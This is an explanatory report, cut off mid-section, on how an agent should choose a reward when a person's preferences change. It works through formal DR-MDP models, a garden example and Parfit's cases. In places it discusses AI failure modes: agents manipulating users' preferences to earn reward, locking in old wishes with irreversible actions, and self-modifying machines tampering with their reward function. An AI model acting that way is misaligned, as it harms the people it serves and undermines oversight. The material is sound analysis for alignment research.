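# Which reward should an agent optimize when a person's wishes change over time? Formal models and their failures

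## How a changing reward is modelled, and the example used throughout

When a person gives a task to an agent, which may be a program, a robot or a human assistant, the agent needs a way to tell good results from bad ones. In economics and artificial intelligence, the usual standard is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing that happens. The agent tries to make the total as large as possible. Most of the theory treats this function as fixed, but a person may want one thing at the start of a long task and something else by the middle. The agent then has to choose a single course of action when there are two reward functions.

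Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the difficulty with a woman called Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. Even if the assistant knows exactly what she wanted both times, it still needs a rule for which request should count. It could follow her first wishes, her latest ones, whichever she holds at the moment, or a weighted mixture, or it could rule out plans that would leave any version of Alice worse off, but each of these rules fails in some cases.

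*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological evidence that changes of this kind are ordinary. Adolescents give extra weight to novelty and their peers' approval, while older adults give extra weight to close relationships. Hunger and arousal alter how impatient people are, and people who planned to wait for a reward can come to want it immediately as it gets closer. Yet the main techniques for teaching AI systems what people want make little allowance for such changes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's preferences, train a reward model on them, and then optimize a language model against that reward model (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Carroll and colleagues point out that existing alignment techniques generally rely on a single static reward function.

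### The Markov decision process

The standard model of acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that spans economics and machine learning, credits it to Bellman and Howard, around 1960. An MDP has four parts, $\langle S, A, T, R\rangle$:

- $S$, the set of states the world can be in;
- $A$, the set of actions open to the agent;
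- $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$;
- $R(s, a, s')$, the reward for that move.

"Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. The agent acts for an episode of $H$ steps, numbered 0 to $H-1$. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state (often one action has probability 1), and its expected return is the average total reward it brings in over the episode:

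$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return. Many textbooks assume the process runs forever and discount later rewards by a factor below 1 so that the sum stays finite. A short episode needs neither an infinite horizon nor discounting.

Bellman's method finds an optimal policy by working backwards. Write $V_t(s)$ for the most that the agent can expect to collect from step $t$ onwards, starting in state $s$, and set $V_H(s)=0$. Then

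$$V_t(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+V_{t+1}(s')\right]$$

The agent works out the best last action in every state, then the best action before that, and so on back to step 0. The best action can depend on how many steps remain: planting a fruit tree makes sense in the first year of a lease but not in the last. An agent that replans halfway through has no reason to depart from its original plan if $R$ is the same at every step, but it may have one if the reward function can change.

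### Letting the reward depend on the person

Carroll and colleagues extend the MDP with a second kind of state, which belongs to the person and not to the world. Their dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) is the tuple

$$M=\langle S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ T,\ \{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle$$

Here Θ is a set of reward parameters. A reward parameter θ represents whatever in the person determines how they evaluate outcomes at a given time. Carroll and colleagues also call it a cognitive state, since preferences, beliefs and emotions may all contribute to it. Each θ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s,a,s')$. The transition function $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ now describes how the world state and the reward parameter change together, and a policy $\pi(s,\theta,t)$ may depend on both of them and on the time. A self is the person at one time, with the reward function they then hold.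 A person therefore has one self for each time step in the episode, though several selves may share a reward function.

The family of reward functions needs a careful reading. $R_\theta$ covers every possible transition, including those that take place when the person no longer holds θ. Alice on day one has opinions about what she eats on day thirty, and Alice on day thirty may have opinions about day one. A single meal thus gets two marks, and the DR-MDP contains both without putting either above the other. (An ordinary MDP is the special case in which Θ has one member.)

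A simple way to build such a family is to list the goods a person might care about and let θ be the weights on them. *BECON* (2026), a method for agents whose users' priorities drift, has this form. The environment returns a vector of $K$ rewards, one for each objective, and the user's current preference, which plays the role of θ, turns the vector into a single number. The preference and a budget for costs may both change from step to step while the environment stays the same. *BECON* calls this task drift and distinguishes it from environment drift, in which the transition probabilities or the underlying rewards and costs change.

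Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent knows every $R_\theta$ and the rule by which θ changes. In practice the agent would have to learn both, which adds another difficulty. The assumption is still useful because any problem that remains under it cannot come from the agent's ignorance.

### What may count as a change of reward

What to include in θ is partly a modelling choice. Carroll and colleagues give a practical definition, in which $R_\theta$ is the function obtained by applying the best available reward-learning method to the person as they are now. By that definition, almost anything that alters a person's answers is a change of reward. Carroll and colleagues admit that this is odd, and think that new beliefs, passing urges and a full stomach should generally not count. But current methods have trouble separating these from preferences, and the formalism does not specify whether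 they count.

The distinction matters most for beliefs, because a change of belief need not put the earlier and later selves in conflict. Suppose that a woman who asked for a bed of vegetables finds out that the soil contains lead, and now asks for flowers. Her request has changed, but what she cares about (healthy food first, say, and a pretty garden second) has not, and her earlier self would also have asked for flowers if someone had told her about the lead. A rough test is therefore whether the earlier self would still disagree if she had the later information. If she would not, the agent has no conflict of wishes to settle. Kanwal and Tran's model makes this separation, with one variable each for the world, the person's preferences and the person's beliefs about the world.

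The test can be hard to run. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of clips of a self-driving car. Every clip showed legal driving, and in each pair one car was faster and the other more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. The analysis covered 46 people in each group and included only the answers they gave with extremely high confidence. Those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. People's written comments about the car's skill also shifted, so the most likely explanation is that the videos changed what they thought of its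 skill but not their attitude to safety. A method that inferred rewards from the comparisons alone could still produce two different reward functions.

Economists, by contrast, have tended to assume, perhaps wrongly, that a person's fundamental preferences stay fixed. In standard rational choice theory, as Dietrich and List (2011) describe it in *A model of non-informational preference change*, every change in what a person chooses comes from new information. Stigler and Becker (1977) defended a strong version of this view, writing, in a sentence quoted by Carroll and colleagues, that "no significant behavior has been illuminated by assumptions of differences in tastes". Assuming fixed tastes may be sensible when explaining a market, because it makes the explanation simpler, but it does little to help an assistant that has Alice's two instructions unless someone can identify a single stable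 function behind both. Dietrich and List reject the restriction because it leaves out changes that come from experience or from psychological shifts that involve no new information.

Satiation can be modelled more simply, without changing θ. A person whose freezer is full of beans stops wanting more, but if the world state $s$ includes the freezer's contents, a single reward function can value the tenth kilo less than the first. θ can stay fixed because the same person with the same freezer contents would always value another kilo equally.

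An agent may have little reason to follow even a real change of mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates "legitimate" changes in moral preferences, which an AI system should take into account, from "illegitimate" ones, which it might do better to ignore. On this view, telling them apart requires knowing how the change came about. Later answers deserve more weight than earlier ones if they rest on more thought, but may deserve less if they are hasty. A DR-MDP records that θ changed and how likely the change was, but not how it came about.

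### Change that comes from outside

An agent rewarded for a person's satisfaction may earn that reward more easily by changing the person than by serving them. Much of Carroll and colleagues' work concerns this danger. For example, an assistant trained on Alice's future satisfaction could learn to stop her worrying about her health. She would then eat badly and still be satisfied.

Outside change excludes such cases. It is change in θ whose probabilities are the same whatever the agent does. To put this as a condition on the transition function, let $w$ be the part of the world state that the agent's actions cannot affect, such as the date or the weather. Then

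$$P(\theta_{t+1},w_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)=P(\theta_{t+1},w_{t+1}\mid \theta_t,w_t)$$

The right-hand side omits both the action $a_t$ and the rest of $s_t$. The second omission is as important as the first, because the agent's earlier actions shaped the rest of $s_t$, and if θ depended on it the agent could steer the person indirectly. The full freezer example fails this condition when the agent grew the beans. Multiplying these probabilities across steps and summing over the possible values of $w$ gives the probability of any whole sequence $\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}$, and the policy does not appear in the product.

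This matches what Carroll and colleagues call an "uninfluenceable" reward. Their definition uses an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which does nothing at every step and so reveals how the person would have developed if left alone. The reward is uninfluenceable when every policy π gives the same distribution over sequences of θ:

$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)=P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

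Research on inventories and other resource problems uses the same split under another name, the MDP with exogenous inputs. In *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a shop's orders change its stock but not its customers' demand. Demand still affects what the orders are worth, so *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) makes the reward at each step depend on the exogenous input at that step. This choice needs little defence for demand, since nobody would value Tuesday's sales at Friday's level of demand, but it is disputed when the exogenous input is a person's wishes.

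Outside change includes the effects of growing older, the turn of the seasons, or an illness that the agent has no part in. It does not include tastes that develop from what the agent itself supplies. Kanwal and Tran go much further, arguing that interaction constructs preferences and that AI systems inevitably take part in this process. That seems right for a video feed or a companion chatbot, so outside change is a poor approximation there. It is a better approximation for an agent that tends a garden or manages a pension, where the person's wishes change mostly because of events in their own life.

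The restricted case is also a logical place to begin because DR-MDPs with outside change are a subset of all DR-MDPs. An objective that fails on them therefore fails as an objective for DR-MDPs in general, and manipulation cannot be the cause. But an objective that behaves well under outside change may still reward manipulation when the agent is capable of it. The restricted case also removes some distinctions between objectives. For example, one of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare requires the agent to maximize reward while leaving the person's natural development alone, and under outside change every policy meets that constraint.

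### The garden bed

This report compares objectives by applying each one to the same small example, which is original to the report.

An agent tends a garden bed for six steps, 0 to 5, so $H=6$. The bed starts bare. The person wants vegetables at steps 0, 1 and 2. From step 3 on she wants flowers, and she still wants them after the last step. The agent cannot hasten or delay this change. Her wishes change because she used to judge a garden by the food it produced and now judges it by how it looks. In the terms of *A model of non-informational preference change*, a different dimension of the garden has become "motivationally salient". The change is not caused by new information about the soil or by a surplus of vegetables.

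At each step the agent plants vegetables, plants flowers, or keeps what is there. Planting takes the whole step and yields no reward. The selves at steps 0 to 2 share one reward function and are called "the vegetable self"; those from step 3 on are called "the flower self". Keeping vegetables for a step yields 1 to the vegetable self, and keeping flowers for a step yields 2 to the flower self. Each self gets 0 from the other crop. In DR-MDP terms, $S$ combines the three possible states of the bed with the step number, which serves as $w$. Θ has two members, and θ always switches from the first to the second at step 3.

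Each plan is scored with a pair of numbers, the vegetable self's total followed by the flower self's. Each self judges all six steps, whatever the person wants at the time. If the agent plants vegetables at step 0 and keeps them for the other five steps, the vegetable self counts 1 for each step of keeping and the flower self counts nothing, so the plan scores (5, 0). If the agent plants and keeps flowers instead, the flower self counts 2 for each step of keeping and the vegetable self counts nothing, so the plan scores (0, 10).

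| Plan | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetables throughout | plant veg. | keep | keep | keep | keep | keep | (5, 0) |
| Flowers throughout | plant fl. | keep | keep | keep | keep | keep | (0, 10) |
| Vegetables, then flowers from step 3 | plant veg. | keep | keep | plant fl. | keep | keep | (2, 4) |
| Flowers, then vegetables from step 3 | plant fl. | keep | keep | plant veg. | keep | keep | (2, 4) |

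A plan that keeps vegetables for $v$ steps and flowers for $f$ steps scores $(v, 2f)$, and each replanting reduces $v+f$ by one.

The plans in the last two rows both score (2, 4). One gives the person vegetables while she wants vegetables and flowers while she wants flowers, and the other always gives her the crop she does not want at the time. Their scores match because each self judges the whole episode and does not care at which step its crop is in the bed. The pair of scores is therefore enough for any objective built from the selves' judgments of the whole episode. An objective that depends on which self is present at each step also needs the rows of the table.

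The totals 2 and 4 are kept separate because adding them would assume that a unit of reward to the vegetable self is worth the same as a unit to the flower self. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists contest such comparisons, both between people and between the selves of one person. Writing the rewards as 1 and 2 makes the totals easy to add, but deciding whether to add them is part of choosing an objective.

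### When no plan is best for every self

Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when no policy is optimal for all of its reward functions at once. Write $J_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected return of π when $R_\theta$ scores every step. The DR-MDP is ambiguous when no π satisfies

$$J_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ J_\theta(\pi')\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta\text{ and every policy }\pi'$$

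Θ contains only reward functions that the person can come to hold. If a policy satisfies the condition, it is the natural choice, and the change of reward makes no practical difference.

The garden bed is ambiguous because the vegetable self's only best plan is vegetables throughout, the flower self's only best plan is flowers throughout, and the agent cannot follow both. The plans conflict because each self has wishes about steps that belong to other selves. Even if replanting took no time, the vegetable self would still want vegetables at steps 3, 4 and 5, when the person no longer does. The conflict also does not depend on the units. Doubling every number that the flower self assigns would change the pairs but not either self's favourite plan.

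Many changes in θ cause no ambiguity. If a person's liking for vegetables triples, their favourite plan stays the same. It also stays the same if a bad mood takes three points off everything, provided that the agent cannot affect the mood. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the general result behind the mood example. If the reward is the sum of two parts, and one part depends only on things the agent cannot affect, then any policy that is optimal for the other part is optimal for the whole reward. An agent can therefore ignore such moods, but it has to account for a change that reorders the plans.

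### Every scoring rule gives an ordinary MDP

In an ambiguous case, somebody has to decide how to combine the selves' different marks into a single score. Carroll and colleagues express this decision as a function $U(\xi)$, which scores the whole trajectory ξ, the record of every state, reward parameter and action in the episode. The best policy is then the one with the highest expected $U(\xi)$. All but the last of the objectives in this reference can be written as such a function or are ways of replanning with one. The last is a condition on which plans the agent may choose.

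They also prove that for any $U(\xi)$ on a DR-MDP, there is an ordinary MDP, with one fixed reward function, that has exactly the same optimal policies. They construct this MDP in three steps. So once $U$ is chosen, the changing reward is no obstacle to computing an optimal policy.

1. Replace each state with the full history up to that point, $\dot s_t=(s_0,\theta_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,\theta_t)$.
2. Let each transition append the latest action, world state and reward parameter to the history.
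3. Pay a reward of 0 at every step until the episode ends, and then pay $U(\xi)$.

Each trajectory now earns the score that $U$ gives it, and each policy produces that trajectory with the same probability as before. Every policy therefore has the same expected score as under $U$, and the same policies are best. Backward induction applies without change.

Scoring whole histories can require the agent to remember everything that has happened. With three actions at each of six steps, the garden has $3^6=729$ complete histories, though the bed has only three states. Some scoring rules require far less memory. The agent needs to remember only $\theta_0$ if the person's initial wishes decide everything, and needs only the current $\theta$ if each step is judged by the person's wishes at that moment. Carroll and colleagues leave open which other choices of $U$ don't require the full history.

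The theorem holds for every $U$, so it gives no basis for choosing one. Scoring the episode as the vegetable self would gives an MDP whose solution is vegetables throughout, while scoring it as the flower self would gives an equally well-formed MDP whose solution is flowers throughout. The same problem arises in looking for a person's one true reward function underneath the changes. Every choice of $U$ gives a fixed function of whole histories, so there are as many candidates as there are ways to choose $U$.

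Carroll and colleagues argue that the structure of the problem may not even narrow the choice. They describe two cases with identical states, actions, transitions and rewards. In one, an AI system turns a man into a conspiracy theorist. In the other, it nudges a tired woman into exercise that she is glad of afterwards. People tend to favour the original self in the first case and have at least some sympathy for the later self in the second. The AI influences the person in both cases, but the same problem arises without influence. Suppose that the gardener turns to flowers at step 3 because she is coming out of a long depression, during which she could think only of stocking the larder. Or suppose that she turns to flowers because a drug she takes for something else has left her indifferent to food. Many people would side with the later self in the first story and with the earlier self in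 the second. The DR-MDP is the same in both, so any rule that uses only the DR-MDP must recommend the same plan in both.

One reply is that the description is incomplete and the model should include the depression or the drug. That is fair for any single case, but whoever adds the drug to the model must still decide that wishes formed under it count for less. An agent that works across thousands of situations will meet many for which nobody has made that decision in advance.

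## Initial reward: judging everything by what the person wanted at the start

The simplest way to choose among a person's selves is to side with the one who handed over the task. The initial reward does this by scoring every step with the reward function that the person held at step 0:

$$U_{\text{IR}}(\xi)=R_{\theta_0}(s_0,a_0,s_1)+R_{\theta_0}(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\dots+R_{\theta_0}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H)$$

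The world state and action vary from term to term, but the reward function stays the same, and the later reward parameters do not appear.

The initial reward appeals to AI researchers partly because an agent that gets no reward for satisfying a person's later wishes seems to have no motive to tamper with them. Carroll and colleagues report this reasoning but reject it, because the agent may still change the person while getting what the person first wanted. When wishes change only through causes outside the agent's control, this dispute is irrelevant, and the initial reward needs another defence. The obvious one is that a person who gives an instruction can have a claim to see it carried out even after she has changed her mind.

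### Why the plan is consistent

Once the agent knows $\theta_0$, it faces an ordinary MDP with the single reward function $R_{\theta_0}$. Bellman's backward method then gives it a plan for the whole episode. Suppose that the agent stops at step $k$ and works everything out again. The values from step $k$ onwards depend on $R_{\theta_0}$, on the transition probabilities and on the number of steps left. The person's change of mind alters none of these, so the agent gets the same values as before, and the rest of its old plan is still optimal. It may drift between two plans that tie, but it never finds a better one. In the language of planning theory, the agent is not time-inconsistent: it does not abandon its own plan when nothing unforeseen has happened. (It may still use the person's current wishes as evidence. If a sudden interest in flowers tends to come before a house move, the agent should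 prepare for the move, but it judges the result by $R_{\theta_0}$.)

The argument assumes that the agent controls every step. Someone who makes the same plan for herself lacks that control, because by step 3 she will be the one acting and her wishes will have changed. Carroll and colleagues observe that an AI assistant, unlike a human, can credibly commit to a plan, as long as the person cannot switch it off.

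In the garden example, the vegetable self is the initial self, so the agent chooses vegetables throughout, which scores (5, 0). The woman starts to want flowers at step 3, but the agent keeps growing vegetables. If each step is scored by what she wants at that step, the plan earns 1 at each of the first two steps and nothing after that, for a total of 2. Replanting with flowers at step 3 would have earned 6 by the same measure.

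### How much the later self can lose

A loss of 4 may sound tolerable, but the loss has no upper limit. Take an episode of two steps in which the person holds $\theta_0$ at step 0 and $\theta_1$ at step 1, whatever the agent does. Nothing of interest happens at step 0. At step 1 the agent chooses between actions $a$ and $b$, and the two selves value them as follows, with ε and $M$ both positive:

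| | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $R_{\theta_0}$ | ε | 0 |
| $R_{\theta_1}$ | $-M$ | 0 |

The initial reward is ε for $a$ and 0 for $b$, so the agent chooses $a$. By the wishes the person holds at the time, $a$ is worse than $b$ by $M$. The agent's calculation doesn't include $M$, so the agent makes the same choice however large $M$ is, and the loss has no upper bound. This happens even if the initial self only slightly prefers $a$, because any ε above zero is enough.

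The loss can be large even on the flower self's own scale. This matters because multiplying all of a self's rewards by a thousand turns a small loss into a big one without changing any of her choices. Suppose the flower self in the garden detests the sight of vegetables, so that each step of keeping them gives her $-M$, while flowers are still worth 2 and a step spent planting is still worth 0. She would then let $M/2$ steps of flowers become steps of planting in order to turn one step of vegetables into a step of planting, and no change of units affects that ratio. The agent still grows vegetables throughout, and by the wishes held at each step the plan now earns $2-3M$. With the original rewards, the loss also becomes large when the episode is long. If the episode has $H$ steps, replanting at step 3 is worth $2(H-4)$ to the flower self, and she gets none of it.

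Carroll and colleagues show the same thing with Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant encourages him and he becomes a poet, but he then dislikes the life, which lowers his reward by 10 per step. Here the assistant's encouragement causes his change of heart. The two-step construction shows that an agent can do unlimited harm of this kind even to a person whose wishes it never influenced.

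### Ignoring the later self and closing off her options

There is a further danger when the agent can influence the person's wishes, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If a man believes in conspiracy theories when the episode starts, the initial reward favours feeding him more of them, and if he stopped believing, it would favour drawing him back in. When wishes change only through outside causes, the agent cannot prevent or reverse the change. The gardener comes to want flowers at the same time whatever the agent does, and the agent keeps pursuing what she wanted at the start.

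Her freedom to want flowers is worth less, though, if she can no longer grow any. Suppose the agent can also plant Jerusalem artichokes, which spread underground and can never be removed from this garden. If the vegetable self values them at 1.1 per step, the agent plants them, because 5.5 is more than 5. When the woman takes the bed back after step 5, she still wants flowers, so the bed is useless to her. This damage occurs after the episode ends, and $R_{\theta_0}$ doesn't measure it anyway.

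The agent may have a reason to prefer the irreversible crop. Suppose the woman can dismiss the agent at step 3 and replant the bed herself. Ordinary vegetables would then give the vegetable self a total reward of only 2. Artichokes, which she values at 0.5 per step, would give her 2.5 because her later self cannot dig them up. The agent therefore plants a crop that the vegetable self likes half as much and the flower self does not want at all.

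### Which day counts as step 0

Under this objective, only the initial self's wishes count, so the outcome can depend heavily on when the episode begins. Suppose the woman's contract with the agent ends after step 2 and she signs a new one the next morning. The flower self is the initial self for the new contract, so the agent plants flowers at step 3, and the garden ends up with (2, 4). Under a single six-step contract, the agent would have kept the vegetables. If the episode had begun a year earlier, when she wanted a lawn for her children, the agent would still be maintaining a lawn.

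Carroll and colleagues' table of optimal policies shows the same dependence. In their example of the woman an AI system can nudge to exercise, a system optimizing the initial reward always leaves her alone if she was tired when the episode began, and always nudges her if she was energetic.

A defender can reply that step 0 is not arbitrary, because that is when the person gave the instruction. This reply is fair if there was one considered instruction, but weak if step 0 is only the day somebody installed the software. It also bases authority on the instruction rather than the date, so a later instruction would seem to have authority too, unless there is some other reason to prefer the earlier one.

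One philosophical argument for giving priority to present values comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit uses an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a young man values spontaneity and risk but expects to value security and status in twenty years. Parfit thinks the young man need not give those future values equal weight now, or avoid signing petitions that might embarrass him in respectable middle age. If the young man regards the future values as worthless, Parfit argues, it would be irrational to give them the same weight as the values he believes in. This is part of Parfit's case for the present-aim theory, on which a person's reasons for acting come from what they want and value now.

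Carroll and colleagues describe the theory as broadly equivalent to the initial reward, but add that this may hold only if the agent replans. The qualification matters because the theory goes by what a person values now, and that can change. When the man is forty-five, under the theory he should act on security and status. He has good reason to instruct an agent by his youthful values when he hires it, but no reason to keep endorsing that instruction once he no longer believes in them. Parfit says that someone who loses a desire through a change of mind can usually ignore it, since it rested on a judgement he now rejects. He makes an exception for the minority of cases in which we regard the change as a corruption.

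The initial reward looks even odder when a wish fades without any change of judgement. From the age of 7 to 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He did stop, though he never came to think poetry less worthwhile. He expects most people would find it hard to believe that the old wish gives him a reason to write poems now. An agent that had taken its reward function from him at seven would still be trying to make him a poet.

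### Alice's instruction

The case for the initial reward is strongest when the person foresaw the change and asked the agent to resist it. Alice did this when she told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If the assistant drops that instruction as soon as she asks for a burger, she gained nothing by giving it. An assistant that optimizes the initial reward refuses, and many people would want it to.

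It is less clear that they would want this *because* her wish for healthy food came first. Parfit considers someone who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. When he does beg, the friend can reasonably refuse, and Parfit explains this by saying that addiction clouds judgement. He says the same of Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast before his ship passed the Sirens. But Parfit observes that most of us think people whose judgement is not clouded can always release others from commitments made to them. He gives the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general then tells them to forget that order and retreat, they should retreat.

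We can test why the initial reward seems right in Alice's case by reversing the order of her wishes. Suppose that Alice, ravenous after a long shift, tells her assistant to order fast food every evening and to ignore any healthy resolutions she makes later. The next morning, rested and fed, she asks for vegetables. The initial reward now requires burgers. Few people would agree that the assistant should order them, though the first instruction is as explicit as in the original story and anticipates the second just as well. In the original story, most people seem to be following Alice's clearer judgement, which happened to come first.

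The original story also leaves open why she wants the fast food. If she has a craving, Parfit's explanation applies. But if she thought calmly for a month and decided that she would rather enjoy her meals than live as long as possible, she is in the general's position, and the assistant needs another reason to refuse her.

### The Russian nobleman

Parfit gives an example that doesn't involve clouded judgement. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will automatically give the land away, and which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he tells her. If he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased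 to exist and that the man who remains is only his corrupted later self.

In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit supposes that the husband's judgement is sound, and that the wife agrees that people of sound judgement can normally release others from promises. Parfit thinks she may still plausibly regard herself as bound, because she made the promise to the young man she married. She thinks that man is gone, so nobody can release her, much as nobody can release us from a promise to the dead.

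This supports an earlier wish more strongly than Alice's case does, because it doesn't depend on any defect in the later one. But it assumes that a deep enough change replaces one self with another, and that assumption can also be used against the young man. Beck (1989) points out in *Parfit and the Russians* that Parfit holds two principles about promises: only the self who received a promise can release the person who made it, and no self can bind another by its own promise. If the older man has changed too much to release his wife from her promise, then the young man had no right to give away the older man's inheritance.

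The objection seems stronger against the document than against the wife's promise, because the document gives away land that the young man never held, while the consent she withholds is her own. It applies to an initial-reward agent in the same way as to the document. At steps 3, 4 and 5, the agent carries out the vegetable self's wishes on a bed that by then belongs, on this way of speaking, to somebody else.

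Beck also doubts that the two selves are fully distinct. The older man has lost his socialism but not all of his memories, character traits and projects, and his wife made her promise to the whole man, not just to "the socialist aspect of him". He therefore keeps some entitlement to release her from it. She has also changed over twenty years, so her own obligation may have weakened, though this point applies less to a program, which may not have changed at all. If Beck is right, the first self's authority fades gradually, whereas the initial reward gives it the same authority at every step.

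### What the first self has to have asked for

Parfit himself says that a case like the Russian's would be rare. The Russian and Alice both foresaw the change and asked others to hold them to the plan. That is not quite enough to justify following their earlier wishes, since the general also foresaw a contrary order and told his troops to ignore it. But Alice and the Russian also give us some reason to discount their later wishes, because hers come from a craving and his from the loss of ideals that he regarded as essential to who he was. The gardener, by contrast, didn't know that she would come to prefer flowers, asked nobody to stop her, and would not regard her interest in beans as essential to who she was.

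The initial reward can represent a first self who wants her later wishes to prevail. "Grow what I want" can mean "grow vegetables, which are what I want" or "grow whatever I want at the time". If the gardener meant the second, $R_{\theta_0}$ should reward vegetables before step 3 and flowers from step 3 on. The DR-MDP allows this because the state includes the step number, which determines which crop she will want. The agent would then change the bed over to flowers while still optimizing the initial reward.

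The problem arises mainly when people say nothing about later steps because they haven't thought about them. Someone has to fill in those parts of $R_{\theta_0}$, and the easy way is to assume that the person's initial preferences last until the end of the episode. At step 5, the agent then acts on a wish about that step that the woman may never have had.

### A reward model learned once

Developers can adopt this objective unintentionally by learning a reward model once and then optimizing an agent against it. Carroll and colleagues note that this procedure can be interpreted as optimizing exactly the initial reward. That interpretation assumes that all the feedback expresses what the person wanted at the start, that giving feedback doesn't change those wishes, and that the agent maximizes total reward over an episode long enough for the person's wishes to change.

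One example is a therapy chatbot for a man called Charlie. The developers learn a reward model from his current preferences, then train the chatbot on long simulated conversations and score all of them with that model. If Charlie approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he was bound to question them later. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of a task, is nearly equivalent to this approach if the person's wishes don't change during the demonstrations.

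Other ways of collecting feedback produce different objectives. If the person rates each step as it happens, the learned reward function reflects their wishes at each moment. If developers pool answers from different periods or different people, the resulting mixture may not match what any one person wanted at any time. Carroll and colleagues also put the usual training of chatbots in a different class when each conversational turn counts as one step, because developers then optimize one response at a time and don't apply old wishes to distant steps.

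A natural remedy is to learn the reward model again from time to time. Each retraining in effect declares a new step 0. In the garden, the result depends on how soon after the change it comes:

| Retraining | What the agent does | Score | Total by the wishes held at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | keeps vegetables throughout | (5, 0) | 2 |
| Just before step 3 | plants flowers at step 3 | (2, 4) | 6 |
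| Just before step 4 | plants flowers at step 4 | (3, 2) | 4 |
| Just before step 5 | keeps vegetables, since it is too late to replant | (5, 0) | 2 |

Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining may fail where the agent has influence, because a person whose old preference the agent has kept in place will express it again. This worry does not arise when the change comes from outside. The woman's new answers will show that she wants flowers, and the agent will act on them if there is still time. But retraining cannot remove artichokes that are already planted, and it treats every change of mind alike. If the developers collect new answers from Alice when she is hungry, the new reward model will favour fast food and ignore her request for protection. If they collect them from the Russian in middle age, the estate will stay in the family. If they retrain before every step, the agent will always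 plan the whole future by the latest wishes, which is a different objective with different faults.

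## Current reward without foresight: replanning as if today's wishes will last

An agent that learns the person's wishes afresh before every step never works from an old reward function, but it still has to plan, and for that it needs some assumption about what she will want later. The simplest assumption is that she will go on wanting what she wants now. At each step $k$ the agent looks for the policy that is best for the rest of the episode by the reward function she holds at that step:

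$$\pi_k\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=k}^{H-1}R_{\theta_k}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\ \Big|\ s_k\right]$$

The agent takes the first action of $\pi_k$ and discards the rest of the plan. At step $k+1$ it repeats the calculation with $\theta_{k+1}$. The reward function in the sum has the subscript $k$, not $t$, so the agent evaluates future steps by the person's current wishes too.

This procedure, current reward with replanning, does not score whole episodes. The agent maximizes a different reward each time θ changes, so its actions may not add up to a plan that any self would have chosen.

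### A rule for machines that rewrite themselves

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) traces the procedure to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on "Gödel machines", which can change any part of their source code, including the part that computes their reward. If such a machine tries to maximize the output of its future reward function, it can do very well by installing a function that always outputs the maximum. Schmidhuber's remedy was to have the machine simulate possible futures and score them with its current reward function, so that a future in which a rewritten function outputs huge numbers while no work gets done scores badly.

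Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. An earlier paper, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), describes scoring futures by the "current or initial" reward function, as if the two were interchangeable. The choice matters little for preventing tampering, because the agent can't retroactively alter either one, but the two differ as soon as the person changes her mind.

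The rule still leaves open what the agent assumes about its own later actions. Everitt and colleagues describe a "TI-ignoring" agent (TI is short for time-inconsistency), which chooses each action as if it controlled all the later ones and would never receive another reward function. In reality it will choose those later actions by later reward functions. In the language of planning theory it is a naive planner. (A "TI-considering" agent, like the foresighted planners that the economist Robert Strotz described, predicts what its later selves will do and plans around them.)

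Ignoring the change makes the computation easier because the agent doesn't have to forecast θ or work backwards through the choices of later selves. It still needs a model of how the world responds to its actions. Some ordinary learning algorithms may plan this way without anyone intending it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which values an action on the assumption that the best available action will follow, is naturally TI-ignoring. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may be TI-considering.

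### Rocks and diamonds

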